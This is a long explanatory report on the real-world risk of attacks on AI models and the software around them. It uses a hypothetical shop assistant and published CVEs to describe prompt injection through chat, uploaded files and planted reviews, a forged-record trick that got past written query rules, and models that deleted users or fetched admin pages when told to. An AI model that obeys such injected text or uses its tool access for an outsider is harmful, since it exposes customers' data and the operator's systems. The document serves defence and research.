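# Real-world risk of attacks on AI: evidence from models and the software around them

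## AI models, AI applications and the attacks on each

An AI model is a trained component that turns an input into a prediction, text or a decision. An AI application is the whole product a company runs, including the model and the code, data stores, tools, passwords and web pages around it. Researchers have been attacking models for more than twenty years, in a field called adversarial machine learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on it from 2021 to July 2024. Most of this research studies a model by itself, but an attacker can target any part of the application, and may find a leaked password or an unprotected admin page before considering the model.

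People disagree about whether the published attacks matter in practice. The answer affects whether a company defending an AI application should spend its money on hardening the model or on repairing the software around it.

### A support assistant for an online shop

Suppose an online shop runs a chat assistant. Customers reach it through a web interface with a chat box and a button for uploading files. The assistant uses a language model that the shop downloaded from a public repository and then fine-tuned (trained further) on two years of its own support conversations. A document store holds the returns policy, product manuals and files customers have uploaded. A database tool lets the model look up orders and record refunds. The application also stores credentials, such as the password to the order database and a key for the email service.

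When a customer asks where a parcel is, ordinary code checks the customer's login, searches the document store for relevant passages and assembles a prompt, the full text that goes into the model. The prompt contains the shop's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the retrieved passages, descriptions of the available tools and the customer's question. The model returns text, which may be a request to use the database tool. If so, the code runs the lookup with the stored password, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The page then displays the answer. Engineers use the terms "orchestration" and "glue code" for the code that passes text between the parts.

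The developer, the customer, anyone whose file is in the document store, and whoever wrote the tool descriptions can each write part of that prompt. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, treat each piece of the input as something to protect in its own right. They point out that an attacker who controls one piece usually can't read or rewrite the whole prompt but can add to it. Adding to it is enough for several of the attacks below.

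### Attacks on the model

The earliest attack on a model is poisoning, in which the attacker changes training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. For example, a fraudster could make false statements about the refund policy in dozens of support chats, then wait for the shop to fine-tune its model on those chats.

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. NIST describes a widely used method in which the attacker measures the model's loss on the record, a number that is higher when the model's prediction fits worse. Training lowers the loss on records the model has seen, so the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold. In an attack on the shop, a correct guess might reveal that a particular person once complained about a medical product.

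Evasion happens later, when the model is in use: the attacker changes an input so that the model misjudges it. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. Say the assistant also accepts photos and decides whether a returned phone is damaged. The attacker starts with a photo x of an intact phone and looks for the smallest change δ that makes the model f give the answer t, "damaged":

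minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t

A person looking at the altered photo still sees an intact phone.

Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. The attacker sends many messages through the chat box, records the answers and trains a copy on both. The copy has some value of its own, and attackers can also use it to prepare other attacks in private.

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the chat box. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, describes a case very close to the shop's, in which an attacker tells a support chatbot to ignore its guidelines, query private data stores and send emails. In the indirect form, the text is in content the model reads, such as a web page or an uploaded manual,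 and takes effect when someone else asks an innocent question. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre describes a document with a hidden line that tells the model to disregard the user and list any confidential content it can see. Planting such a file in the document store is sometimes called poisoning too, but it leaves the model unchanged, and deleting the file ends the attack.

NIST says prompt injection is possible because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text from a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but nobody has an equally reliable fix for language models.

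### Attacks on the software around it

The best-known catalogues of AI attacks mostly stop here. NIST leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, assumes that ordinary protections are already in place. That limit is sensible for a catalogue of new attacks, but the shop can't assume the same. Its assistant is also exposed to conventional vulnerabilities, meaning software flaws of kinds that engineers knew before AI.

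Code injection occurs when a program runs an attacker's data as code. If the database tool pastes the model's text straight into a command, the database will run any commands the text contains.

Unsafe deserialization occurs when a program runs commands contained in a file while loading it. Python's pickle format, which developers use for model files among other things, allows this by design. If the shop downloads a malicious model and loads it, the attacker's code runs before anyone uses the model. Kiribuchi and colleagues classify this attack as code injection and recommend formats such as Safetensors that hold no executable code.

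In a path traversal attack, the attacker uses a file name such as "../../config/passwords" to make a program access files outside the folder it should stay in. The attacker can supply this name through a file upload or any feature that fetches documents by name.

Missing authentication means that a page or service works for anyone who finds its address. An open admin page for the document store would let a stranger add manuals, including ones that contain an indirect prompt injection.

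An attacker with stolen credentials does not need a flaw in the program. They log in with the database password, which may have come from a leaked file or a tricked employee.

In security engineering, a sink is a point in a program where data takes effect, such as a database query, a shell command or a rendered page. A stranger's text does little damage until it reaches a sink. In the shop's assistant, the model's output reaches at least two, the database and the customer's browser. *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk*, a guide from the US research institute RAND, lists passing model output into other systems without validation as a common failure.

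A combined attack needs both a model-level step and a conventional vulnerability or misconfiguration. For example, a hidden instruction in a manual might get the model to write a malicious database command, which works only because the tool runs commands without checking them. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that either kind of weakness can let an attacker exploit the other.

### What the attacker knows and can afford

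A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. For example, a shop could test its AI assistant against a registered customer who wants an undeserved refund, can send messages and photos, knows nothing about the model's internals and has one weekend. A description such as "someone hacks the assistant" is too vague to count as a threat model.

White-box attackers have full knowledge of the model's internals, black-box attackers see only inputs and outputs, and grey-box attackers fall somewhere in between. NIST defends white-box research as a test against the worst case, but calls black-box attacks the most practical. Because the shop started from a public model, an attacker can download the same base model, develop an attack on it with full access and then try the attack on the shop's assistant. Researchers call this transfer, and it works often enough that keeping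 a model secret gives limited protection.

The query budget is the number of times an attacker can query the model before running out of money or time, or being stopped by a suspicious administrator. Recent black-box evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. Whether that is practical depends on how easily the attacker can make each query. Sending that many is easy when the target is a cloud service that returns a score for every image. When the target is a shop's refund system, each query is a refund claim with a photo attached, and somebody would probably notice by the twentieth. Some transfer attacks need no practice queries on the target.

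The attacks also differ in the access they require. In the studies that Kiribuchi and colleagues tabulate, model extraction requires massive numbers of queries and data poisoning requires a way to tamper with the training data, while many prompt injections require only an ordinary input. One would therefore expect prompt injection to be more common than extraction in practice, but only records of real attacks can confirm this.

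### Records of vulnerabilities

Most such records use two identifiers. A CVE is the public identifier of a specific vulnerability, and a CWE identifies a type of weakness. For example, CVE-2015-1642 is a flaw in Microsoft Office that lets a crafted document run an attacker's code. Its type is CWE-119, a family of memory-handling errors.

That flaw also appears in the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* (KEV), a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* recounts that CISA started the catalogue in 2021 and ordered federal agencies to fix the listed flaws by set dates. CISA reasoned that most flaws are never exploited, and it estimated when it issued the order, *BOD 22-01*, that attackers had used less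 than 4% of all known vulnerabilities. Under a directive of June 2026, CISA now sets priorities by how exposed a system is, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the exploit and what they gain from it.

Under the catalogue's rules, a failed attempt counts as exploitation, SecurityWeek reports, even if the target was a honeypot, a decoy that defenders set up to attract attackers. Scanning for a flaw, publishing code that exploits it and researching an exploit do not count. An entry therefore shows that attackers tried to exploit a flaw, but not whether they harmed anyone.

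### From demonstration to harm

"This attack is real" can mean at least four different things.

| Stage | What has happened | In the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | Researchers or testers showed that the attack works | A researcher gets the assistant to record a false refund and reports it |
| Attempted | An attacker tried it on a system in use | A customer's attachment orders a refund, and the model ignores it |
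| Successful | The attack had the technical effect the attacker wanted | The model obeys and records the refund |
| Harmful | Someone lost money, data, service or safety | The refund pays out before staff can cancel it |

A researcher's success against a live product belongs in the first row because no attacker took part. NIST similarly describes researchers' evasions of commercial malware detectors as demonstrations that led to no attacks in the wild. The lower rows also need to be kept separate from each other. ID.me, a US identity-checking service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, but we can't tell from that number alone how many worked or what losses they caused.

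### Four claims that need separate evidence

Arguments about defending AI applications tend to run these together:

- (a) Attacks from the academic literature are rare in practice.
- (b) Attackers reach AI applications mostly through ordinary software.
- (c) Some attacks need both a model-level step and a software flaw.
- (d) Defenders should therefore spend first on the system around the model.

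Claim (a) is about frequency, and low counts are hard to interpret. OWASP (2026) ranked prompt injection first in its latest list of the ten most critical risks to applications built on language models. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, reports that a vote among practitioners made up three quarters of the ranking's weight, and 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases made up the rest. On incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer clean exploits reach the databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had easier ways in, or if databases built for flaws in particular products were bad at recording cases where a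 model followed instructions in untrusted text.

For (b), RAND states without qualification that most real-world failures originate in orchestration and glue code, but it gives no figures. Its category is also broader than the claim, because it includes missing guardrails and agent frameworks with unclear behaviour, which are hardly conventional vulnerabilities, and can include failures that involve no attacker. Claim (c) is much easier to establish because one well-documented case is enough, though it would not show how common combined attacks are.

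Claim (d) is a recommendation, and it does not follow from the other three claims without figures for harm and cost. Suppose attackers break into the shop through ordinary software nine times a year, at a loss of $10,000 each time, and through the model once a year, at a loss of $500,000. The shop has $50,000 to spend on either software repairs or a model defence. Repairs that stop two thirds of the software break-ins save $60,000 a year. A model defence that stops one model attack in five saves $100,000 a year on average, so the shop should buy it, even though nine break-ins in ten come through software. If the defence stops only one model attack in ten, it saves $50,000 and the repairs are the better purchase. Claims (a) to (c) are true in both cases. Claim (c) also doesn't show which side to defend, because blocking either step stops a combined attack, and the cheaper step to block could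 be on either side.

A better argument for (d) doesn't depend on model attacks being rare. OWASP ranks prompt injection first on its list and, Infosecurity Magazine reports, advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach. This advice rests on the premise that nobody knows how to make the model itself safe. NIST partly supports this premise, noting that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers rely on, and that stronger attacks have broken many published defences against evasion. Someone who rejects (a) entirely could accept (d) on this basis, provided that limits in the software can contain a model under an attacker's control at a price the shop can afford.

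## How an attack on a model reaches the software around it

Software can contain the damage from a misled model only if it checks the model's text before acting on it. In the shop's assistant, an attacker's words enter the prompt through the chat box or a stored document. The model turns them into something a program accepts, such as a database command, and a component called a sink acts on the result. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) traced this path for eight kinds of web vulnerability. It concluded that the model usually passes the attacker's influence to a component that would have been unsafe with any untrusted input, rather than creating a new flaw.

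Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, group the routes from model to software into five types, according to what the program does with the model's output. The program may execute the output as code, run it as a query, use it to determine a tool call, display it as a web page, or parse it into a structured message. The researchers count a flaw only if an attacker must go through the model to exploit it, which excludes ordinary bugs in AI software.

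### Generated code

Early language models were unreliable at arithmetic. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on them, therefore included a component that asked the model to turn a maths question into Python code, and then ran the code. It used Python's exec function, which runs any Python code, including commands that read files or contact other machines. A user could enter text that got the model to write a program unrelated to maths, and the server would run it. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), the official record of the flaw, covers LangChain up to version 0.0.131. A calculator that accepts only numbers and arithmetic signs would have given the same answers without letting an attacker run other code.

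Langroid, another toolkit, had a similar flaw in a less obvious place. One of its agents has the model fill in a query plan, a form with a field for a calculation on a table. The agent passed that field to an eval function in pandas, a Python library for tables, so an attacker who influenced the field could run commands on the host machine. According to *CVE-2025-46725* (2025), an entry in the Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV) database, the developers responded by cleaning the input to block "the most common attack vectors".

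Filters of this kind are hard to get right because they have to block every route to a dangerous function, and a language as rich as Python has many. Langroid had added one to fix a related flaw in its agent that answers questions about tables, and OSV's *CVE-2026-25481* (2026) describes a way around it. One of the filter's checks returned "false" on bad input instead of stopping the program, and the filter didn't block access to some of Python's internal attributes. By chaining table operations that the filter allowed, an attacker could reach Python's general eval function and run any code. The developers patched this too.

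### Generated queries

Suppose the shop lets the model write its own database queries, because the developers can't foresee every way customers will ask about their orders. Customer 5 types "Where is my parcel?"

1. The code builds a prompt with the names of the database's tables and columns, the customer's number and the question, and asks the model for a query.
2. The model writes `SELECT status FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 5`.
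3. The code copies the query out of the reply and sends it to the database, using the stored password.
4. The database returns "shipped". The code adds this to the prompt, and the model writes an answer for the customer.

LangChain's database component worked in much this way when Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, attacked a job-listing site they had built with it. The site's database account could read and change every table, and let's say the shop's can too, because the shop uses the same password for the rest of its website. Now customer 5 writes that the refund on order 812 has been agreed and the records should show it. The model writes:

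`UPDATE refunds SET status = 'approved' WHERE order_id = 812`

The code sends this to the database like any other query, and the refund is approved. The customer didn't need to know SQL, the language of database commands. On the job site, a plain English request to change another user's phone number worked in all 30 attempts with GPT-3.5.

The standard defence against SQL injection, the prepared statement or parameterised query, doesn't help here. A programmer writes the command in advance with a gap in it, such as `SELECT status FROM orders WHERE order_id = ?`, and the database fixes the command's structure before it receives the value for the gap. If a visitor types a database command into the order-number box, the database treats the text as an order number and finds no match.

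Prepared statements work because someone trustworthy wrote the command. In the assistant, the model writes the command after reading the attacker's text. The code could still send the number 812 separately, but `UPDATE` and `refunds` would come from the model, and those words make the command harmful. For this reason, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian call prepared statements insufficient when the model generates the structure of the query.

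*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model has no inherent separation between data and instructions within a prompt. The model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can mark some of that text as data and train the model to give it less weight, which makes attacks harder, but the model can still follow an instruction in the marked part.

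Pedro and colleagues also tested written rules as a defense. They told the model to produce only `SELECT` queries, which read data, and to refuse everything else. A crude request to ignore the rule failed, but a longer message succeeded in every run. It contained a forged record showing that the forbidden command had already worked, then repeated the request. They also told the model to show each user only that user's own data, and got around this by claiming to be the user whose data they wanted. These were 2023 models, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found that similar techniques failed on the newer models they tested. But they didn't try to develop better techniques, so a determined attacker might do better.

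The protection from a read-only account doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The shop creates a second database account that can run only `SELECT` and gives the assistant that account's password. The model may still write an `UPDATE` command, but the database rejects it. In tests on a bookshop application, this stopped all the attacks that tried to delete or change records, including one that used text planted in a product review to try to make the assistant replace another user's email address.

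It does nothing about improper reading, since `SELECT email FROM customers` is a perfectly good read-only query. For that, Pedro and colleagues wrote a program that alters the model's query before the database sees it, replacing each sensitive table with the part the current user may see:

`SELECT email FROM (SELECT * FROM customers WHERE customer_id = 5) AS c`

No matter how the model was tricked, customer 5 gets only their own address. Rewriting each query took about two milliseconds. Neither measure stops a planted review from making the assistant give a false answer, because that attack needs no forbidden query.

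The check also has to be in the right place. In CVE-2024-12911, a flaw in the LlamaIndex toolkit, the model's SQL went straight to SQLite, a database engine whose `ATTACH` command can create new files on the server. When Ma and colleagues had AI coding agents repair the flaw, one agent blocked dangerous keywords in the text of the query, which also rejected harmless queries that contained a name like "attach". LlamaIndex's developers had used SQLite's built-in authoriser, which blocks the action itself, however the query is written.

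### Tool calls

The shop still wants the assistant to record refunds, so it might give the model a tool that takes an order number and an amount. A programmer writes the SQL inside the tool and the model supplies only values, so prepared statements work again. But the model could still supply somebody else's order number. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a real case in which a customer chatbot passed any order number it received to a lookup function that never checked who owned the order. The numbers followed a predictable pattern, and an outsider collected other customers' email addresses and delivery details by asking the chatbot for them. The tool can prevent this by checking that the customer owns the order, using the identity from the login and not anything in the conversation.

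Some tools also have flaws of their own. CVE-2025-5277 is a flaw in a program that lets AI assistants run commands for Amazon's cloud services. The program would also run a second, unrelated command added to the end of the first. Developers often run this program on their own computers, where an outsider can't connect to it, but the security company Snyk showed how an attacker could reach it through the model. The attacker hides an instruction in a file in a code repository. When a developer includes that file in a conversation with a coding assistant and asks for something harmless, such as a list of storage folders, the model adds the attacker's command to the tool call. This is a combined attack in the strict sense, because the attacker needs both the flaw in the program and the model to reach it.

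### Pages and parsers

If a web page displays a model's answer without first neutralising any HTML or script in it, the browser will run the script with the access of whoever is viewing the page. This is called cross-site scripting. In a 2024 demonstration against the chat service DeepSeek, a researcher asked the model to decode a scrambled string. The decoded answer was HTML containing a script, and when the page ran the script, it exposed the token that kept the user logged in.

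Someone who types such a string into their own chat attacks only themselves. The string becomes useful to an attacker when it arrives in a document that another person asks the model about, or when the application saves the answer and shows it to someone else. In the shop, that other person could be the employee who reviews support conversations, whose login gives much more access than a customer's.

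Cleaning model-written HTML is an old and reliable remedy, as long as developers apply it at the point of display. ChuanhuChatGPT, a web interface for chat models, had this cleaning switched off (CVE-2024-3402). In Ma and colleagues' study, an AI repair agent added cleaning to the normal processing of messages but missed a second path for messages the program had already formatted, so one attack still got through. ChuanhuChatGPT's developers turned cleaning back on in the component that displays every message.

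The last route is easy to overlook because most developers never read the code involved. To use a tool, a model writes a request as text, which a parser turns into a function name and a set of values. vLLM, widely used software for running models on a server, had a parser for the Qwen3-Coder model that used Python's eval function to work out values of unknown type (CVE-2025-9141). Eval computes whatever expression it receives, which can include a call to the operating system. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), an attacker could reach this code only if the operator had switched on tool calling and selected this parser, and the tool had a parameter whose type the parser did not recognise. The attacker's code would run during parsing, before the tool itself did anything, so the attack could work even with a weather lookup, and restricting what the tool can do would not help.

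The attacker also had to be a logged-in user of the server, and the software company Red Hat gives this in *CVE-2025-9141* as its reason for not rating the flaw critical. That makes sense if people log in to the server directly. But an application like the shop's logs in with its own credentials and forwards customers' messages, so if the other conditions held, a customer might reach the flaw without an account on the model server.

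### The confused deputy

Most of these attacks work the same way. The attacker can't approve a refund or open an internal page, but the assistant can, so the attacker gets the assistant to do it. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its permissions on the instructions of someone who lacks them.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a concert-ticket site called TicketOracle to study the problem in a simple form. Its assistant had one tool, which fetched any web address the model gave it. The site's administration interface could list and delete users, and its only safeguard was that it rejected connections from other machines. The assistant ran on the same machine as the interface, so an outsider who got the model to fetch an administrative address gained access to it.

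They tried four such attacks, ten times each, on seven models in April 2026. The order to delete a user worked all ten times on five of the models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 never obeyed any of the four. But all ten attempts were in a single conversation, so an early refusal probably made later ones more likely, and ten refusals are weaker evidence than they would be from separate conversations. Claude's refusals grew shorter and firmer as the conversation went on.

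Next they put a list of permitted addresses in the prompt and told the model to refuse all others. This stopped every direct request. They then planted a review on the site claiming that an administrative address had been added to the list, and had an innocent user ask about reviews. Llama 3.3 fetched the address and revealed the administrators' details in all ten attempts, up from six without the list. They had also reworded the planted review, so the list may not have caused the increase, but it clearly gave no protection. The other six models ignored the review once the list was in place.

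David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", unlike an ordinary deputy, which developers can repair. Like OWASP, he would limit what a fooled model can do. He favours a rule, which came out of an online discussion, that a model reading text from some party keeps only that party's privileges. For example, while the shop's assistant handles a message from customer 5, its tools should be able to do only what customer 5 could do on the website.

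A prompt usually contains text by several people, and the safe choice is to limit the model to the privileges of the least privileged author. This can block legitimate work. An assistant that has just read a manual from an unknown supplier could no longer record a refund, even for a customer with a valid claim. To avoid this, some designs give the model that reads untrusted text no access to the tools.

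### From the software to the model

An attacker can also start with a conventional vulnerability and use it to change the model or its inputs. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of a code injection flaw that lets an attacker alter the model's inputs and so mislead other users and other AI agents.

The shop's standing instructions are probably stored in a configuration file or a database table. Anyone who can edit that file or table can change how the assistant behaves in every conversation. They don't need a clever prompt injection, because the model receives their text as instructions from its developer.

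Attackers also have reason to target chat history. The forged record that fooled GPT-3.5 had to fit inside a customer's message, but someone with write access to the stored conversations could insert a realistic earlier turn in which the assistant had already approved the refund. Some assistants also keep a long-term memory of facts about the user. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe how a malicious web page could make a logged-in user's browser send a request to the assistant's memory service. If the service doesn't check where the request came from, it stores whatever the attacker wrote, such as a false account number for payments. The attack takes effect only when the user asks the assistant for payment details, perhaps weeks later. They constructed this scenario by analogy with known attacks and did not test it.

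The document store is an easier target in many applications, since an attacker can plant a manual there through an open admin page. If the manual then leads the model to write a harmful database query, the attack has gone from software to model and back to software. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that companies can update such stores without touching the model, and that many do so continuously. A planted document would therefore take effect without a new release or the review that a release might receive.

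Changing the model takes more work or better access. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues distinguish attackers who can change the training data, and so only influence the resulting model, from those who can change its weights. The weights are the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour, so someone who can overwrite the weights file can replace the shop's model with their own. The shop could detect the swap if it had recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of the original file. But the fingerprint can't show that the original was free of malicious behaviour because, as Cesarano and Monperrus note, nobody can work out how a model will behave by inspecting its weights.

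### Model files that run code

Weights are only numbers, but a pickle file stores them as instructions for rebuilding Python objects, so loading the file can run an attacker's code. One kind of instruction tells Python to call a named function with given values. Legitimate files use it to reconstruct the model's parts, but a malicious file can use it to call a function that runs operating-system commands.

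CVE-2024-11394, a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library, let a crafted model file run code. Ma and colleagues cite it as a conventional vulnerability that people easily mistake for an AI one. Cesarano and Monperrus write that in February 2024 researchers reported about a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, that would run malicious code on any machine that loaded them.

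Safetensors closes this route, but it doesn't protect against weights that someone has trained to misbehave. Those weights load without trouble and answer most questions normally. The shop needs the safe format to protect its server, but it also has to get the model from a source it trusts so that its customers don't receive bad answers.

### Paths and probabilities

Tracing an attack path shows that an attack is possible. How often it happens depends on whether anyone tries, whether the model complies, and whether the vulnerable configuration is in use, and a technical analysis usually measures at most one of these. When Ma and colleagues tested repairs, they replayed fixed malicious outputs instead of running a live model. This was the right way to test whether the code was safe, but it doesn't measure how often a model would produce such outputs. TicketOracle's results show how much that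 can vary, since the same application was highly vulnerable with one model and resisted every attempt with another.

Vulnerability labels can also omit a model's part in an attack. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) examined an advisory for spacy-llm, a library that connects language models to text-processing software. The advisory correctly labels the flaw as code injection, but the label doesn't record that an attacker can reach it through prompt templates and model-written text. A count of vulnerabilities by label would therefore not show that the attack involved a model.

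Severity scores describe what an attacker could achieve, so a high score doesn't show that anyone has exploited a flaw. CISA gave LangChain's maths flaw 9.8 out of 10 and judged that attackers could automate the exploit and take complete control. In February 2025, 22 months after the flaw became public, the agency listed known exploitation as "none".

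## Published threat models compared with how AI is used

An attack that works in a technical analysis can happen in practice only if somebody has the access it requires. Researchers who publish attacks choose what access to assume as part of the threat model. Since at least 2018, critics within the field have complained that many of these threat models don't match what a criminal could or would do. Later studies tested this complaint by counting the assumptions researchers make and by asking practitioners what outsiders can access.

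### Attackers who need an invisible change

The early criticism was about evasion. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked at papers on defending models against altered inputs and found well over fifty that used nearly the same rules. The attacker receives an input x, drawn at random from the data, whose correct answer is y. The attacker may add any change δ smaller than a fixed budget ε, and looks for the one that raises the model's loss L the most:

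maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

The researcher then reports how often the model gets the altered inputs wrong. The value of ε is a poor measure of what people can see, although a small ε is supposed to mean that they can't see the change. For example, moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible but usually counts as a large change.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that an attacker could exploit only by making an invisible change to its input, and found no compelling example. The most popular example in the literature was a stop sign with subtle alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. Someone who wants to cause a crash could knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which takes no expertise and works from every angle. A malware author isn't limited to invisible changes either, and can rewrite a program in any way that leaves it working.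 At a checkpoint with a face-recognition camera and a guard, an impostor would rather wear a good mask, which fools both, than patterned glasses that fool only the camera.

The argument also applies to the shop's returns check. An employee who opens the fraudster's invisibly altered photo will see an intact phone and reject the claim. A photo of somebody else's broken phone fools both the model and the employee, and the fraudster can find one without knowing anything about machine learning.

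Real attackers also have constraints, but different ones. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or film it off a television, as long as viewers can still follow the fight. A spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with a fake face doesn't need it to look natural to anyone. Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to start with a case like these and derive the rules from it.

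Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, reached a similar view after a team with full access attacked deployed systems that had millions of users. They found that vulnerabilities often came from the code that combined the outputs of several models. In one case, a model that should have stopped invalid inputs let them through, so later models processed data they were never designed for. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed this. The team seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even though they knew every component, and they suggested that a system should stop answering someone who has sent several wrong inputs. One team's experience doesn't show how common such flaws are elsewhere, but few outside researchers get to examine deployed systems this closely.

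One reply to the critics is that researchers should study attacks before attackers use them. *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay on the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's blog, compares the field with cryptography in the 1990s, when researchers regularly broke new defences soon after publication and the science took years to settle. Gilmer and colleagues accept that researchers should consider hypothetical threats, but would give priority to realistic ones. Getting ahead of criminals is a good reason to study evasion, but a weaker reason to study invisible changes in particular, because future fraudsters will have no more use for them than today's do.

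### Counting what researchers assume

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. They classed 88 as adversarial machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers. Companies often combine such networks with simpler methods. The paper describes Facebook's spam detection, which mixes machine learning with other techniques in every layer of the system. Few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful.

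Only 3 of the 88 papers gave the cost of an attack in money, and those 3 counted expenses but not people's time. Researchers usually count queries instead, but an attack that uses fewer queries can take longer. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first to submit. Both teams relied only on their own expertise. A phisher in a hurry might well prefer the third-place team's approach.

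"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients," by Apruzzese and colleagues, takes its title from a common way of finding adversarial examples. The attacker computes a gradient, which shows how the model's loss would change if each part of the input changed slightly, and therefore which pixels to alter. Computing it exactly requires the model's internals. The paper argues that real attackers use simpler tactics, and the phishing pages it examines, which had confused a commercial detector, support this view. But Apruzzese and colleagues end their slides by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

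The slides set out four positions:

1. Threat models should describe the whole system. A spammer wants to deliver spam, which means getting past every layer of a filter, and has no interest in fooling one model for its own sake.
2. Threat models should include costs on both sides, human work among them. Attackers avoid expensive attacks, and developers won't build a defence against an attack they consider unlikely. A defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge is still valuable, because most real attackers have limited knowledge.
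3. Companies and academics should work together more, for example through bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws) and by publishing outlines of how real systems fit together.
4. Researchers should release their code, and the field should treat mistakes in it as something to learn from. Only half of the papers had public code.

The count is good evidence about research habits, but it covers a period before language-model applications were common and doesn't directly measure what attackers do. The slogan about gradients also supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could follow much the same strategy without a gradient by trying random changes and keeping the best ones. An attacker who computes gradients on a private copy of a model sends the target only the finished input. The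 defender would have trouble telling how the attacker made it, so a lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that nobody uses gradients.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the criticism. It calls gradient attacks impractical against systems that detect network intrusions, because outsiders can't see or query the model, and because the measurements these systems use depend on one another and are hard to change separately. However, it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others for the absence of real cases, and it uses the argument to support its own proposal to avoid resource-intensive defences. It is therefore better evidence of what some researchers believe than of what attackers do.

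### What practitioners say outsiders can reach

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who build AI systems to compare published threat models with how AI is used. They recruited respondents between April and July 2023 through personal contacts, social media and online communities. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions, and people with several AI projects answered for only one of them. About half had models in production.

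The researchers chose the six attacks that academics study most. The shop example covered four of them: poisoning, evasion, model extraction and membership inference. The fifth is the backdoor, in which the attacker trains a model to misbehave when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase, and to work normally otherwise. The sixth is attribute inference, in which the attacker uses the model's weights to work out a general property of the training data, such as the share of customers from one country.

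The survey asked about access to training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs. The comparison below matches the answers to the attacks.

| Attack | What an outsider must be able to reach | Respondents who allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and the model's inputs | 4.7% |
| White-box evasion | The model and its inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | The model's inputs | 34.6% |
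| Model extraction | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | The model's weights | 4.8% |

Every attack was possible against at least one respondent, so this survey doesn't show that academic attacks are unrealistic. But the white-box attacker, who appears throughout the literature, had the necessary access to about one system in 25. A third of respondents let outsiders send inputs and see outputs but kept the data and the model private, and a quarter gave outsiders no access at all.

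These percentages are somewhat low because they include people who skipped questions. Among those who answered all four access questions, about 44% allowed access to inputs and outputs but nothing else. The figures also leave out access that only employees and clients have. But a respondent who says that outsiders can "access" training data may mean only that outsiders can read it, and poisoning requires changing it.

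#### How much data an attacker could change

Few companies give outsiders access to their training data, but many collect data from public sources that outsiders can edit. Grosse and colleagues compared the fraction of training data that attackers change in published papers with the fraction that respondents took from public sources. The attacker changed 10–30% of the data in 13 of 17 poisoning papers and more in another 3. In backdoor papers, the attacker changed 10–30% in 20 of 32 and less in the other 12. Among respondents, 30% used no public data and 20% used some but less than 10%. At most 11% took 10–30% of their data from public sources, and up to 30% took more.

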